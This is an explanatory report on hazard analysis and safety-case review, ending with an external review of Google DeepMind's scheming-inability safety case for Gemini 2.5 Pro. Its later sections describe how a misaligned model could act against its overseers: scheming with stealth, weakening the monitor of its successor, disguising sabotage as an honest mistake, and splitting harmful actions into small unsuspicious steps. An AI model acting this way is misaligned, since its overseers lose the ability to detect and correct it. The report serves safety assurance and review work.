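Nobody had a complete list of the hazards in these comparisons, so the researchers could measure each method only against what other analysts had found. Accident records provide a more independent standard. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) cites earlier experiments by Suokas in which HAZOP found 89% of the hazards that it was designed to find and that anyone in the experiment had identified. It found only 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. Even 71% may be too high, because accident reports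 contain only hazards that have already caused an accident.

STPA is therefore a good way to find omissions, but it doesn't prove that the auditor has found them all. If she has time for a second method, FMEA is a sensible choice because it starts from components, so she will tend to look in different places.

### Starting from capabilities or from hazards

Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for frontier AI because most don't begin with this kind of analysis. These cases usually start with a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and then present an argument that the model lacks them or that safeguards contain them. In established industries, by contrast, safety management "always begins with scoping the system and its context" and identifying its hazards. Engineers then remove the hazards they can, reduce the risk from the others, and decide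 whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The order of the analysis affects what the developer notices. One influential paper on AI safety cases limits itself to catastrophes, which it defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a slightly wrong goal learned in training becomes a hazard only when it could cause that much harm, and who decides. A developer that starts from catastrophes may never examine how the same flaw could harm users psychologically. Most of the company frameworks that SaferAI scored have a similar gap.

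The critics' own example covers weapons capabilities and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, two hazards that researchers had already identified. It therefore shows how to build an argument about known hazards, but not how to discover new ones. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which hazardous events the developer of a frontier model should identify.

A developer could reply that a hazard analysis needs a defined use, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. The Loviisa pump has one function, but the same language model may write poetry for one customer and issue refunds for another. Doshi and colleagues, though not responding to this criticism, limited their work to agents with a specific task because the wide scope of general-purpose agents makes it difficult to state precise safety requirements.

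This is a good reason not to expect one complete hazard analysis of a model that millions of people use for different things, but the developer should still analyse the uses it knows about. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent inside an AI company with only public information. Their question about who can pause the AI matters however customers use the model. A retailer that uses the model to issue refunds can analyse that use, as the auditor did.

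Dangerous capabilities are still worth testing for, because some harms would be so severe that a developer should look for them whatever the system's intended use. Mylius suggests using STPA alongside capability thresholds and prioritizing the hazards that could do the most damage. A company that does this can make a stronger argument about those hazards, but it shouldn't claim to have looked for every hazard.

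### What the diagram leaves out

Everything after the second stage depends on the diagram. If the analyst leaves out a person, a device or a command, she never asks the four questions about it, writes no loss scenario for it, and derives no safeguard. Her results can still look complete, because if she draws six commands and misses a seventh, she fills all 24 cells of her table.

Leveson and Thomas describe how an anti-theft device in rental cars once brought the car ferries in Washington state to a standstill. A local rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The cars' engines were off during the crossing, so the ferries' movement triggered the device, and drivers couldn't leave the ferries until enough tow trucks arrived. Few analysts would have included the device in their diagram of the system, and one who drew only the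 ferries, their crews and the docks would have had no reason to ask about it.

The study of the collision-avoidance system may contain a similar omission. The published diagram has boxes for the radar, the brakes and the engine, but none for the driver, and neither method identified a hazard from human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system doesn't involve much human input. But the system warns the driver first and brakes only if the driver fails to respond, so it seems worth considering that the driver might ignore or misunderstand the warning.

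The refund auditor's diagram leaves out the company that supplies the language model. If the supplier installs a new version, her 200 test e-mails will have tested a system that is no longer in use. Carlucci and colleagues identified a version of this danger, in which a company upgrades its model but keeps monitors adjusted for the old one. They used another method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks for ways that ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm even when every safeguard works as designed.

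Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to draw the system's boundary around the parts that its designers can at least partly control. This is usually sensible, but an auditor could take it as a reason to leave out the supplier, which the retailer doesn't control. She can still include the retailer's decision to accept a new version, which it does control. If she then asks what happens when nobody approves the change, she can identify a missing safeguard, a rule that the agent can't use a new version until someone has tested it.

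Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different diagrams of the same system and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which make an analyst's judgements visible so that others can challenge them. Koivisto reports that nuclear experts considered the diagram the most useful part of STPA because it gave specialists from different fields a single picture to discuss. The auditor could show her diagram to the support staff and the engineer, who know about undocumented commands.

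She could also ask a colleague to draw a second diagram without seeing the first, much as outside reviewers sometimes draw their own risk pathways for a company's safety case. Caseley and colleagues compared the hazard analyses of two companies competing for a British defence contract. The companies worked from the same requirements, with similarly qualified staff and almost the same number of hours, using HAZOP, checklists and past experience. Halfway through, they had identified 56 hazards between them, but only 22 were on both lists. Excessive vibration was on only one company's list, and inadequate ventilation was only on the other's.

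Some of the differences arose because the two companies were designing different equipment. By the end, they had 35 of 46 hazards in common, and the ministry told the winner about some hazards it might have missed. Comparing the lists was quick for an experienced engineer, except where one company had listed several specific hazards and the other a single broad one. The comparison could not reveal hazards that both companies had overlooked.

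## Searching a safety argument for unanswered doubts

Once a developer has chosen its safeguards, it has to argue that they are enough. That argument can leave something out even if the hazard analysis behind it was good. An auditor can look for gaps by asking what would make each step of the argument wrong.

### How an argument can look complete

Engineers usually draw a safety argument as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation, which Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, describe as the most widely used notation, claims are rectangles, reasons are parallelograms and pieces of evidence are circles. The top claim divides into smaller claims until every branch ends in a circle. If the retailer drew a tree for its refund agent, one branch might look like this:

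- *Claim*: the $100 cap keeps losses small.
- *Reason*: if no single refund can exceed $100, losses will be small.
- *Evidence*: the cap blocked test refunds of $100.01, $250 and $5,000.

The branch looks finished because the claim has a reason, the reason has evidence, and the evidence is true. If the retailer forgot something, the drawing has no empty box to show it. Real safety cases are also much harder to read than this one. Yu and colleagues mention that an air traffic control case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who struggle to find the argument may check its presentation more than its content.

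Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, give an example in which the gap is easier to see. A safety case for a medical device names three design errors in its keypad that could cause users to enter wrong settings. It shows that the designers dealt with each one and concludes that the keypad's design won't cause wrong entries. This conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that there are no other such errors. A safety case that goes through a system's hazards one by one likewise depends on its list of hazards being complete.

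### Doubts about claims, evidence and reasons

A doubt of this kind, called a "defeater", can target a claim, the evidence for it, or the reasoning that connects them. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate all three with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird.

| Target | Specialists' name | Tweety | The $100 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | Rebutting defeater | Tweety is a penguin | Last month's accounts show $30,000 in wrongful refunds |
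| The evidence | Undermining defeater | Tweety is really a bat | The auditor tested a copy of the agent, and the live version has a different cap |
| The reason | Undercutting defeater | Tweety is a bird, but too young to fly | One person can obtain many refunds of less than $100 |

Doubts about reasons are especially useful for finding missing safeguards, because they can be correct even when every test result is good.

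The doubt about the $100 cap is justified. The auditor's hazard analysis had already led her to a limit on the total refunded for each order, but a customer can place many orders. Suppose someone buys 60 items in separate orders, falsely reports each as damaged, and receives $90 for each. He collects $5,400, even though no payment exceeds the cap and the agent never refunds the same order twice. Several people could do this at once. At 40 refunds an hour, the cap would allow the agent to pay out almost $96,000 a day, but the retailer is prepared to lose only $50,000.

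The retailer therefore lacks a cumulative limit. It needs, for example, a monthly limit on what each customer can receive. Because a person can open several accounts, it also needs a daily limit on what the agent can pay out before an employee checks the payments.

### Eliminative argumentation

Goodenough and colleagues turned the search for doubts into a method now called eliminative argumentation. It rests on an idea that goes back to Francis Bacon, that a claim deserves confidence only to the extent that someone has removed the reasons for doubting it. On this view, a successful test counts only if it removes a particular doubt.

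Here is the method applied to one part of the keypad argument:

1. *State the claim.* The keypad's markings are unambiguous.
2. *List reasons it might be false.* Experts might find an ambiguous marking, or users might misread the keys.
3. *Look for evidence that removes each doubt.* A design review found no ambiguities, and the logs from user trials show no errors.
4. *Doubt the evidence and the reasoning.* The experts may have reviewed an old design, or reviewed it badly. The logs may be inaccurate. The trials may have been too few, or the users or the conditions may have been untypical.
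5. *Remove these doubts too, where possible.* For example, the review followed accepted practice, so there is little reason to think that it was done badly.
6. *Count what remains.*

In step 4, six doubts replace the two broader ones from step 2. In the example, the analysts remove four of the six, leaving the possibilities that the users or the conditions were atypical. They write the result as 4|6, read as "four out of six". Goodenough and colleagues stress that this is not a fraction and has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true.

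The original safety case ended with the logs as evidence. The analysts kept asking questions and found two gaps in the evidence. To address them, developers would need to run trials with more typical users in more typical conditions.

The method also changes what engineers look for. People who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* reports that the software company asks its engineers to argue that the system is *unsafe*, so that the same bias helps them find problems.

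### Why the count leaves out unlisted doubts

The retailer's staff could improve their score by looking for doubts less carefully. Suppose they list ten doubts about the refund agent and remove eight, for a score of 8 out of 10. One of the remaining two is that a single person can obtain many refunds. If nobody had thought of that doubt, the score would have been 8 out of 9, although the agent is the same. If they had missed the other one too, the score would have been 8 out of 8, which Goodenough and colleagues define as total confidence.

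Let *N* be the number of doubts that matter, *n* the number that someone has listed, and *i* the number of listed doubts removed. A result of *i*|*n* means that *n* − *i* listed doubts remain. The number of unlisted doubts is *N* − *n*, which nobody can calculate from *i* and *n* alone. A result of 8|10 is possible whether 10 doubts matter or 1,000.

Splitting doubts also changes the count. If the staff divided one of the eight removed doubts into five smaller ones, they would have removed 12 out of 14 without learning anything new.

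Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that the total is "not so interesting" and care mainly about which doubts remain. An auditor should also focus on which doubts remain, because she learns very little from knowing only that there are two. To see what is missing, she needs to know what each doubt is, for example that nobody has tested the keypad with typical users.

Goodenough and colleagues also include in the argument a doubt about whether the designers identified all the relevant design errors. This is a good habit because it shows readers that the list may be incomplete. Evidence about the three known errors can't remove that doubt, so the auditor needs evidence about the search, such as who looked for errors, what methods they used and how long they spent. Even a thorough search might miss some errors, and Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can in principle keep raising doubts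 forever.

### Assurance 2.0

Eliminative argumentation tries to refute every reason why the top claim could be false. In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, the developer instead makes a positive argument for the claim, and challengers use defeaters to attack it. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) divides the assessment into three parts.

The first is logic: each claim has to follow from the claims directly below it. If it follows only under certain conditions, the developer states them in a "sideclaim", which needs its own support. This requirement would expose the problem with the $100 cap. "No single refund exceeds $100" doesn't imply "losses are small" unless the number of refunds is also small. The retailer would have to add the sideclaim "the agent can pay only a limited number of refunds", and would find nothing that makes it true.

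Next, challengers look for defeaters, which are doubts about the safety argument. They or the developer investigate each doubt in a small argument of its own, which either confirms or refutes it. If they confirm the doubt, the developer has to change the system or the safety argument. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) recommends keeping refuted doubts on record with their answers, so that later developers and assessors can see what others have considered.

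The developer can also accept a doubt without removing it, but only after showing that it poses negligible risk. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a residual doubt. For example, the retailer might accept that a change in exchange rates could occasionally let through a refund worth $101. It couldn't accept the missing cumulative limit, because the possible loss is far from negligible. The number of residual doubts matters too, since hundreds of minor warnings from a code-checking program are more worrying than a few dozen.

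In the optional last part, assessors estimate their confidence as a probability, but only if the argument has passed the first two parts.

Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. That is a very demanding standard for an AI agent whose behaviour nobody fully understands. Still, an auditor can check whether every recorded doubt has either a refutation or a reason for accepting it, and treat any doubt with neither as unfinished work.

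Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument that an AI system can't give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They recommend including challengers from outside the company whose explicit goal is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. (Outside reviewers have since used the approach on a Google DeepMind safety case.) Barrett and colleagues also suggest that developers decide which doubts to investigate first by considering how likely each doubt is to be correct, how much it would damage the argument's logic, how much it would reduce confidence in the top claim, and how much work it would take to resolve.

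### Confidence scores that barely change

Executives deciding whether to release a system may want a single number for how much confidence the safety case deserves. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one, usually by scoring the evidence and combining the scores up the argument tree. In a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of these methods. They made mostly small changes to the inventors' examples and checked whether the results were still believable.

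They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. Two of the others had no example they could reproduce, and the third's example was unsuitable for the test. In six of the twelve, good evidence about some hazards could hide missing or contrary evidence about others.

One of their arguments covered 21 hazards. With good evidence that every hazard had been dealt with, the method gave the safety claim a score of 0.801 out of 1. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence about one hazard with strong evidence that it had not been dealt with. The score fell only to 0.765, which was still acceptable under the method. When they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as one large hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the score fell to 0.079. The score therefore depended far more on how an analyst divided up the hazards than on strong evidence that one of them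 was still dangerous.

Another test directly concerns omissions. One input to a method proposed by Zhao and colleagues is the assessor's confidence that the list of hazards is complete. Their example is an argument that a system is safe because its developers eliminated two hazards. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence that the list is complete. The table shows their results beside those from the formula that Bloomfield and Rushby now recommend.

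| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence in safety, Zhao and colleagues | Confidence in safety, Bloomfield and Rushby |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09% |

With the older method, an assessor who is almost certain that the list is incomplete still ends up 86% confident that the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby treat completeness as a sideclaim and multiply confidence in it by confidence that the developers dealt with the two listed hazards. The example assumes 90% for the latter, so the middle row is 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%. They misquote the lowest input as 0.01%, so the last row applies their formula to NASA's figure. They add that nobody should calculate the last row, because an argument with such a doubtful sideclaim would already have failed the test of logic.

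This is a much better formula, but somebody still has to estimate how complete the list is. Before the audit, the retailer's staff had never thought of repeated refunds, but they might still have been 95% confident in their list of hazards. The formula would then have given them a reassuring result.

Multiplying creates a different problem in a long argument, because each added part lowers the overall confidence. Barrett and colleagues applied two older formulas from Assurance 2.0 to a fragment with only seven parts. To reach 95% confidence overall, they needed about 99.3% in every part, since 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. They doubt that anyone could justify such high figures for judgements about what people might do with an AI system. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either formula for general use, because both give very low confidence in the top claim of almost any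 large argument. In their new method, the formula depends on whether several claims cover different circumstances or support the same conclusion in different ways.

Graydon and Holloway acknowledge that a numerical method that fails in some cases could still be more accurate on average than unaided judgement, but nobody had shown this. Only two of the twelve methods came with any empirical assessment, one an experiment with 31 students and the other a survey of 21 safety experts. Barrett and colleagues found that trying to estimate the numbers can improve a safety case, even though the numbers are hard to defend. An auditor could use the numbers to find weak steps to work on, but shouldn't rely on a high total as evidence that nothing is missing.

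### A taxonomy of doubts

An auditor who can't think of more doubts can consult a list of the kinds other people have raised. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts doubts found in a search of twenty years of publications into seven categories. For each category, the table gives an example, usually about small drones, and a question the auditor could ask about the refund agent.

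| Category | Example from the taxonomy | Question for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The wind is below the limit now, but it could be gusty | Does limiting each refund limit the total? |
| Context | The pilot miscalculates how long the flight will take | Could support staff misread the log? |
| Validity of evidence | The wind tests left out turbulence | Do the 200 test e-mails resemble real attacks? |
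| Requirements | The diagnostics don't check the communications system | Does any requirement mention earlier refunds? |
| Structure | The transmitter fails and there is no backup | Who can stop the agent if the engineer is away? |
| Adversaries | Someone jams the radio on purpose | Could one person open 50 accounts? |
| Uncertainty | Something unforeseen confuses the obstacle detector | What has nobody thought of? |

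Several of these questions lead to gaps that the auditor found by other methods. The list would have saved her time, although she would still have needed to know enough about refunds to turn "adversaries" into a question about multiple accounts. The last question doesn't help much, because giving unknown problems a category doesn't make them easier to find.

The evidence behind the taxonomy is thin. Companies publish few safety cases, and many of those don't mention defeaters, so Gohar and colleagues had only six safety arguments, from ten papers. Some of these came from their own work on drones. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, and that people who follow them closely may be less creative in thinking of new doubts. They have tried the taxonomy on another drone system but haven't tested whether it helps reviewers find more doubts.

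### Defeater cards

Reviewers can also lose track of doubts they have already found. An engineer may raise a good objection in a meeting, accept the answer, and leave the company. A year later, the system changes, the answer stops being true, and nobody remembers the objection.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard record for each doubt. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for good documentation, which they arranged under who, what, when, where, why and how. For the missing cumulative limit, the retailer's card might read:

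- *Who*: an outside auditor with experience of payment systems.
- *What*: one person can obtain many refunds of less than $100. She found this by questioning the reason behind the claim about the cap.
- *When*: during the first audit, before the retailer added any cumulative limit.
- *Where*: the step from "no single refund exceeds $100" to "losses are small".
- *Why*: the agent could pay out almost $96,000 a day.
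- *How*: add monthly and daily limits. Reconsider them if the retailer raises the cap or starts selling in another country.

The last entry may be the most useful, because a future employee can see from it when to reopen the question. The card should also include any objections to the doubt and the replies to them. Gohar and colleagues argue that rejected arguments can be as informative as accepted ones. If the retailer had dismissed the doubt because "customers rarely order more than twice a year", an auditor could check whether that was still true.

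Cards don't help find doubts that nobody has raised, and filling in 16 items for every small worry would take a lot of time. Gohar and colleagues have tried the format in two case studies but have not yet tested it with users.

### Using language models to raise doubts

Language models can produce hundreds of doubts, so several groups have tested whether those doubts are any good. In a 2024 experiment by Viger and colleagues, a model generated 171 doubts about two industrial safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from damage. Two reviewers scored how well each doubt identified the flaw, where it was, and why it mattered. They gave each of these three parts a 0 if it was absent or unsuitable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable.

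*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) used Cohen's kappa to measure how far the reviewers agreed. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. For the cruise control, the reviewers gave the same score for "why" to 42 of 75 doubts, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

That result is less bad for the model than it sounds, because both reviewers thought most of its explanations were good. One gave "why" the top score for 55 of those 75 doubts, and the other for 50. When both reviewers give mostly top scores, they will often agree by chance, which makes a high kappa difficult to reach. They disagreed about which explanations were weak. Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to score the doubts automatically, and it reached an average F1 of 0.84. But the software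 learned from the same two reviewers, so this shows that a program can imitate their judgement, not necessarily that it can recognise an important doubt.

Yu and colleagues gave four models explicit review criteria and had them assess the whole argument in safety cases from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The models found some real problems, but they also invented others and made comments too generic to help a developer. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still needed to correct the reviews.

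The most critical assessment, NASA's *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), found 14 works on using language models with safety arguments, but only eight described a test of how well the models performed. Four quizzed models on the rules for drawing safety arguments, which the models could have learned from online manuals. Six checked whether a model could reproduce something people had already written. In one of these six, researchers asked a model for doubts about 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and it fully matched more than half of the doubts people had listed.

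Graydon and Lehman object that the human examples were published before the models' training ended, so the models may have been repeating what they had read. The examples were also small academic ones that left out much of what a real aircraft certification requires. Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies had not shown that the models were effective. Scoring a model against a human list also gives it no credit for finding a doubt that people missed, although that would be its most valuable contribution to a search for omissions.

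Researchers also ask whether searching for defeaters (doubts that could undermine a safety argument) adds to hazard analysis or merely repeats it. Some published examples are ordinary failures, such as a power cut, which a hazard analysis should already include. The answer probably depends on the doubt. "The payment service might go offline" belongs in the retailer's hazard analysis, but "a cap on each refund doesn't limit the total" identifies a flaw in the retailer's reasoning.

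Most of these results are now old. The NASA assessment dates from May 2025, and the four models that Yu and colleagues tested have all been replaced by much stronger ones. Today's models probably raise better doubts and make fewer generic comments, but scoring them only on how well they match a human list is still a flawed test. Researchers could learn more by removing a necessary safeguard from a sound safety case and seeing whether the model raises the right doubt. They should also include some unaltered cases to count false alarms.

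Graydon and Lehman also suggest comparing a model with a person using a checklist of common doubts. A checklist costs almost nothing, so a model that does no better would be hard to justify. They point out that supervising a model is a different task from finding doubts oneself, and that nobody knows how well people supervise one. The refund agent's auditor should consult a model, like a published list, only after her own analysis. If she starts with 50 plausible doubts from a model, she may spend the day sorting them and never ask whether a customer can place another order.

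## Rebuilding the analysis independently: the review of a Google DeepMind safety case

A reviewer who works through a developer's argument step by step spends most of her time on subjects the developer chose. To find what the developer never considered, she can redo the analysis independently. She describes the system, works out how it could cause harm and which safeguards it needs, and compares her results with the developer's.

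Suppose the refund agent's auditor and the retailer each list the ways the agent could lose money. If a danger appears only on her list, the retailer may have missed it or dismissed it without recording why. If it appears only on the retailer's list, she missed it. The lists don't show which explanation is right, so she has to ask about each difference.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, April 2026) used this approach to examine an argument that Google DeepMind had published in May 2025 about its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such outside scrutiny is rare. Feakins and colleagues listed research on safety cases for alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended) and found that none of it had been formally peer reviewed.

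### What Google DeepMind argued

An AI model is scheming if it secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", rather than trying to prove that the model had no such goals. It argued that the model lacked two abilities needed to cause such harm: stealth, the ability to act without overseers noticing, and situational awareness, the ability to discover and use facts about the setting it is running in.

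The argument has two branches:

- *What severe harm requires*: a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
- *What the model lacks*: Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have both. The evidence is its performance on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

The first branch of the argument is that the model can cause severe harm only if it has both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness. The second is that the model does not have both. If both branches are true, the model cannot cause severe harm. But if a model can cause severe harm without stealth, the first branch is false, and even a perfect test showing that the model has no stealth would not show that it is safe.

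Google DeepMind supported the stealth requirement with this premise: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." By this reasoning, if ordinary employees can't get past a company's checks, an AI system under the same checks would have to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause severe harm.

### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and testing AI models, although some had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method of claims and recorded doubts. Bloomfield also co-wrote the paper, so its favourable verdict on the method is not independent.

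The team worked in this order:

1. They read about safety cases and Assurance 2.0.
2. Each member read Google DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts.
3. They examined the purpose, scope and logic of the argument.
4. They built their own model of the system.
5. They brainstormed ways the system could cause severe harm, called risk pathways, and worked out four of them in detail.
6. They weighed the evidence and searched for counter-examples.
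7. They wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

The reviewers recommend that outsiders form their own view of the risks before looking at the developer's. They only partly followed this advice, since they read the paper in step 2 and didn't develop their own pathways until step 5. A future team could have some members build the system model and the pathways from product descriptions before opening the safety case.

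When the members pooled their notes from the independent reading in step 2, they already had many of the problems that the later steps would develop. The more experienced members had spotted more of them. At the end of the review, the team returned to these notes and found four significant points that the structured work had not developed, including that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. The reviewers don't report how many problems each step uncovered, so it is hard to say how much the later work added. A team with only a week could probably learn a lot by having several experts read the case separately.

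### What the reviewers could not find

The reviewers compared the published case with what they would expect from an established safety-critical industry, and found several things missing.

| Missing item | What Google DeepMind published | What the reviewers did |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of severe harm | Examples such as persuasion and cyberoffence, with no threshold | Set their own threshold |
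| A model of the system | A reference to "AI model X" | Drew a system with eleven components |
| A description of its setting | The phrase "internal deployment" | Considered both Google DeepMind and the whole of Google |
| Hazard-analysis documents | Informal accounts of how a model might sabotage code, research or decisions | Developed four risk pathways |
| A measurable expiry condition | An informal limit of four months for "immediate successors" | Recommended specific triggers for reassessment |
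| Coverage of misuse combined with misalignment | No clear statement of whether the case covers it | Recorded the gap in scope |

In a separate paper, Google DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity", and left society to decide which incidents qualify. The reviewers argued that a developer must still choose a threshold if it wants anyone to check its claim. Their own threshold, taken from New York's RAISE Act and British government security guidance, was a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

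The reviewers' model of the system includes the language model, the software that assembles its instructions, its memory, its tools, the monitors, and the people who assign tasks and approve the results. Because they drew these parts separately, they could see that a deployment might supply abilities the language model lacks. A language model that can't work out where it is running may find the answer in its instructions or in notes from an earlier session. The surrounding software may also split a harmful action into small steps, none of which looks suspicious enough to trigger an alarm.

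Barrett and colleagues overstate this point when they say that Google DeepMind tested only the language model, because they also report that Google DeepMind ran the model as an agent with access to files in the situational-awareness tests. Their criticism elsewhere is more defensible. They note that the tests mostly covered a single session, and so could miss knowledge that a model accumulates over time.

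The deployment setting determines how much damage a model could do. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome, so a model used across the company could affect billions of people. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant company-wide use or something much smaller.

An expiry condition matters because Google DeepMind is trying to make its models better at planning and at understanding their surroundings. These improvements make a model more useful, but they also undermine an argument that it lacks the abilities to scheme. Such a case ages quickly. By the time the review appeared, eleven months after the safety case and well past the four-month limit, Google had already published *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) on a newer model.

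The gap in scope arises from how Google DeepMind sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. If a dishonest employee gave a scheming model access it shouldn't have, the harm would involve both misuse and misalignment. An analyst who studies each category separately could miss this harm.

The reviewers also couldn't tell what the safety case was for. The document describing Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, which suggests that it played some part in the release. But the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its misalignment thresholds as exploratory and "intended for illustration only". The reviewers judged the safety case by standards suited to a deployment decision. If Google DeepMind meant the paper only as research, it had much less reason to include a hazard log or an expiry condition, though the flaws in the paper's reasoning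 would remain.

### Harm that needs neither ability

The four pathways cover more than a model secretly plotting against its developers. In the first, a misaligned model weakens the software that will monitor its successor. In the second, staff rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice a fault. In the third, a misaligned model attacks directly. The fourth begins with an employee's mistake, such as giving a model too much access.

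In one example of the fourth pathway, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of systems close to a live service. The agent alters how the service handles traffic, the automatic tests pass, and a colleague approves the change without noticing the risk. When traffic rises, Google Cloud fails and takes payment companies, airlines and hospitals down with it. The agent hides nothing and needs no special knowledge of its surroundings, so a model could fail every test of stealth and situational awareness and still cause the outage.

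The main claim in the diagram is not limited to scheming, although the paper's text often limits the argument that way and Google DeepMind could object on that basis. The reviewers had asked about the claim before they began, and understood that Google DeepMind had made it broad on purpose, assuming that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. On that reading, the claim covers the outage, and the first branch is false unless oversight would catch the bad change.

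The reviewers judged this example "moderately plausible" without estimating a probability. It came from a brainstorm, so it can show that Google DeepMind's account of what must happen for harm to occur is incomplete, but not how likely the harm is.

### Testing the counter-examples

The reviewers also challenged the premise about people with two accidents in which people under ordinary oversight did great damage without hiding anything. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

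Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and they mention no casualties, so by their definition it was not a severe harm and can't refute the premise. The CrowdStrike outage probably does qualify, although the article they cite gives the British cost as "up to" £2.3 billion. One counter-example is enough to refute a claim that humans cannot do something, so the premise is false as written if the reviewers' threshold is right. Google DeepMind might say that the outage did not significantly harm humanity, but without a threshold of its own it would have trouble showing why.

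It is less clear that we can learn much about sabotage from an accident. Google DeepMind used the premise to draw a conclusion about a model that means to do harm, and the safety case refers to employees who try to sabotage or take over a company. A large company's staff make a huge number of changes, and a few bad ones will get through by chance. A saboteur needs one particular change to get through, which is harder. The company's checks could therefore miss an occasional accident and still stop most saboteurs.

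Even so, the accidents weaken Google DeepMind's inference. They show that a single approved change can be enough to cause one, so a saboteur with the right access might only need to disguise one change as an honest mistake. That takes much less stealth than deceiving colleagues for years. An AI agent may also have far more opportunities than a person, as Google DeepMind acknowledged.

The reviewers' appendix briefly mentions a third case that may be more relevant, the French bank Société Générale. A trader there deliberately concealed unauthorised bets that had cost the bank billions of euros by the time it closed them in 2008. Google DeepMind could still argue that the trader was unusually good at hiding his bets, which would make the case consistent with its theory.

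The counter-examples therefore refute the premise as written, but only partly undermine the narrower premise that Google DeepMind needed. Google DeepMind could repair the argument by claiming that nobody can *deliberately* cause severe harm under the oversight used in a particular deployment without exceptional stealth. It would then need evidence about sabotage in that deployment and would have to stop claiming that the model couldn't cause severe harm in other ways. The diagram labels the support for the original premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

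### Weighing the tests

Two of the reviewers assessed the test results using confirmation theory. For each claim, they asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. For example, a model with excellent stealth should be able to cover its tracks, so failing to do so in a test is good evidence that a model lacks stealth. Failing a long strategy game is weaker evidence, because the model may simply be bad at planning.

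The reviewers concluded that the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on these tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the same abilities in real use. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests examined much the same thing, whether the model would realise that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests provided substantial evidence for Google DeepMind's claim.

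They found this step the least useful. It made them examine the evidence closely, but its results were "not directly useful", and they recommend it only if a team has time to spare. They didn't try to estimate overall confidence in the safety case, because too many doubts remained for a number to mean much.

The reviewers could have saved time by talking to Google DeepMind throughout. They noticed early on that the safety case lacked the system model and the full risk analysis, and then spent much of the project building their own. With closer contact, they could have sent the case back at once and asked for those documents, but they would have lost some of the understanding they gained from doing the work themselves.

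### The three counter-cases

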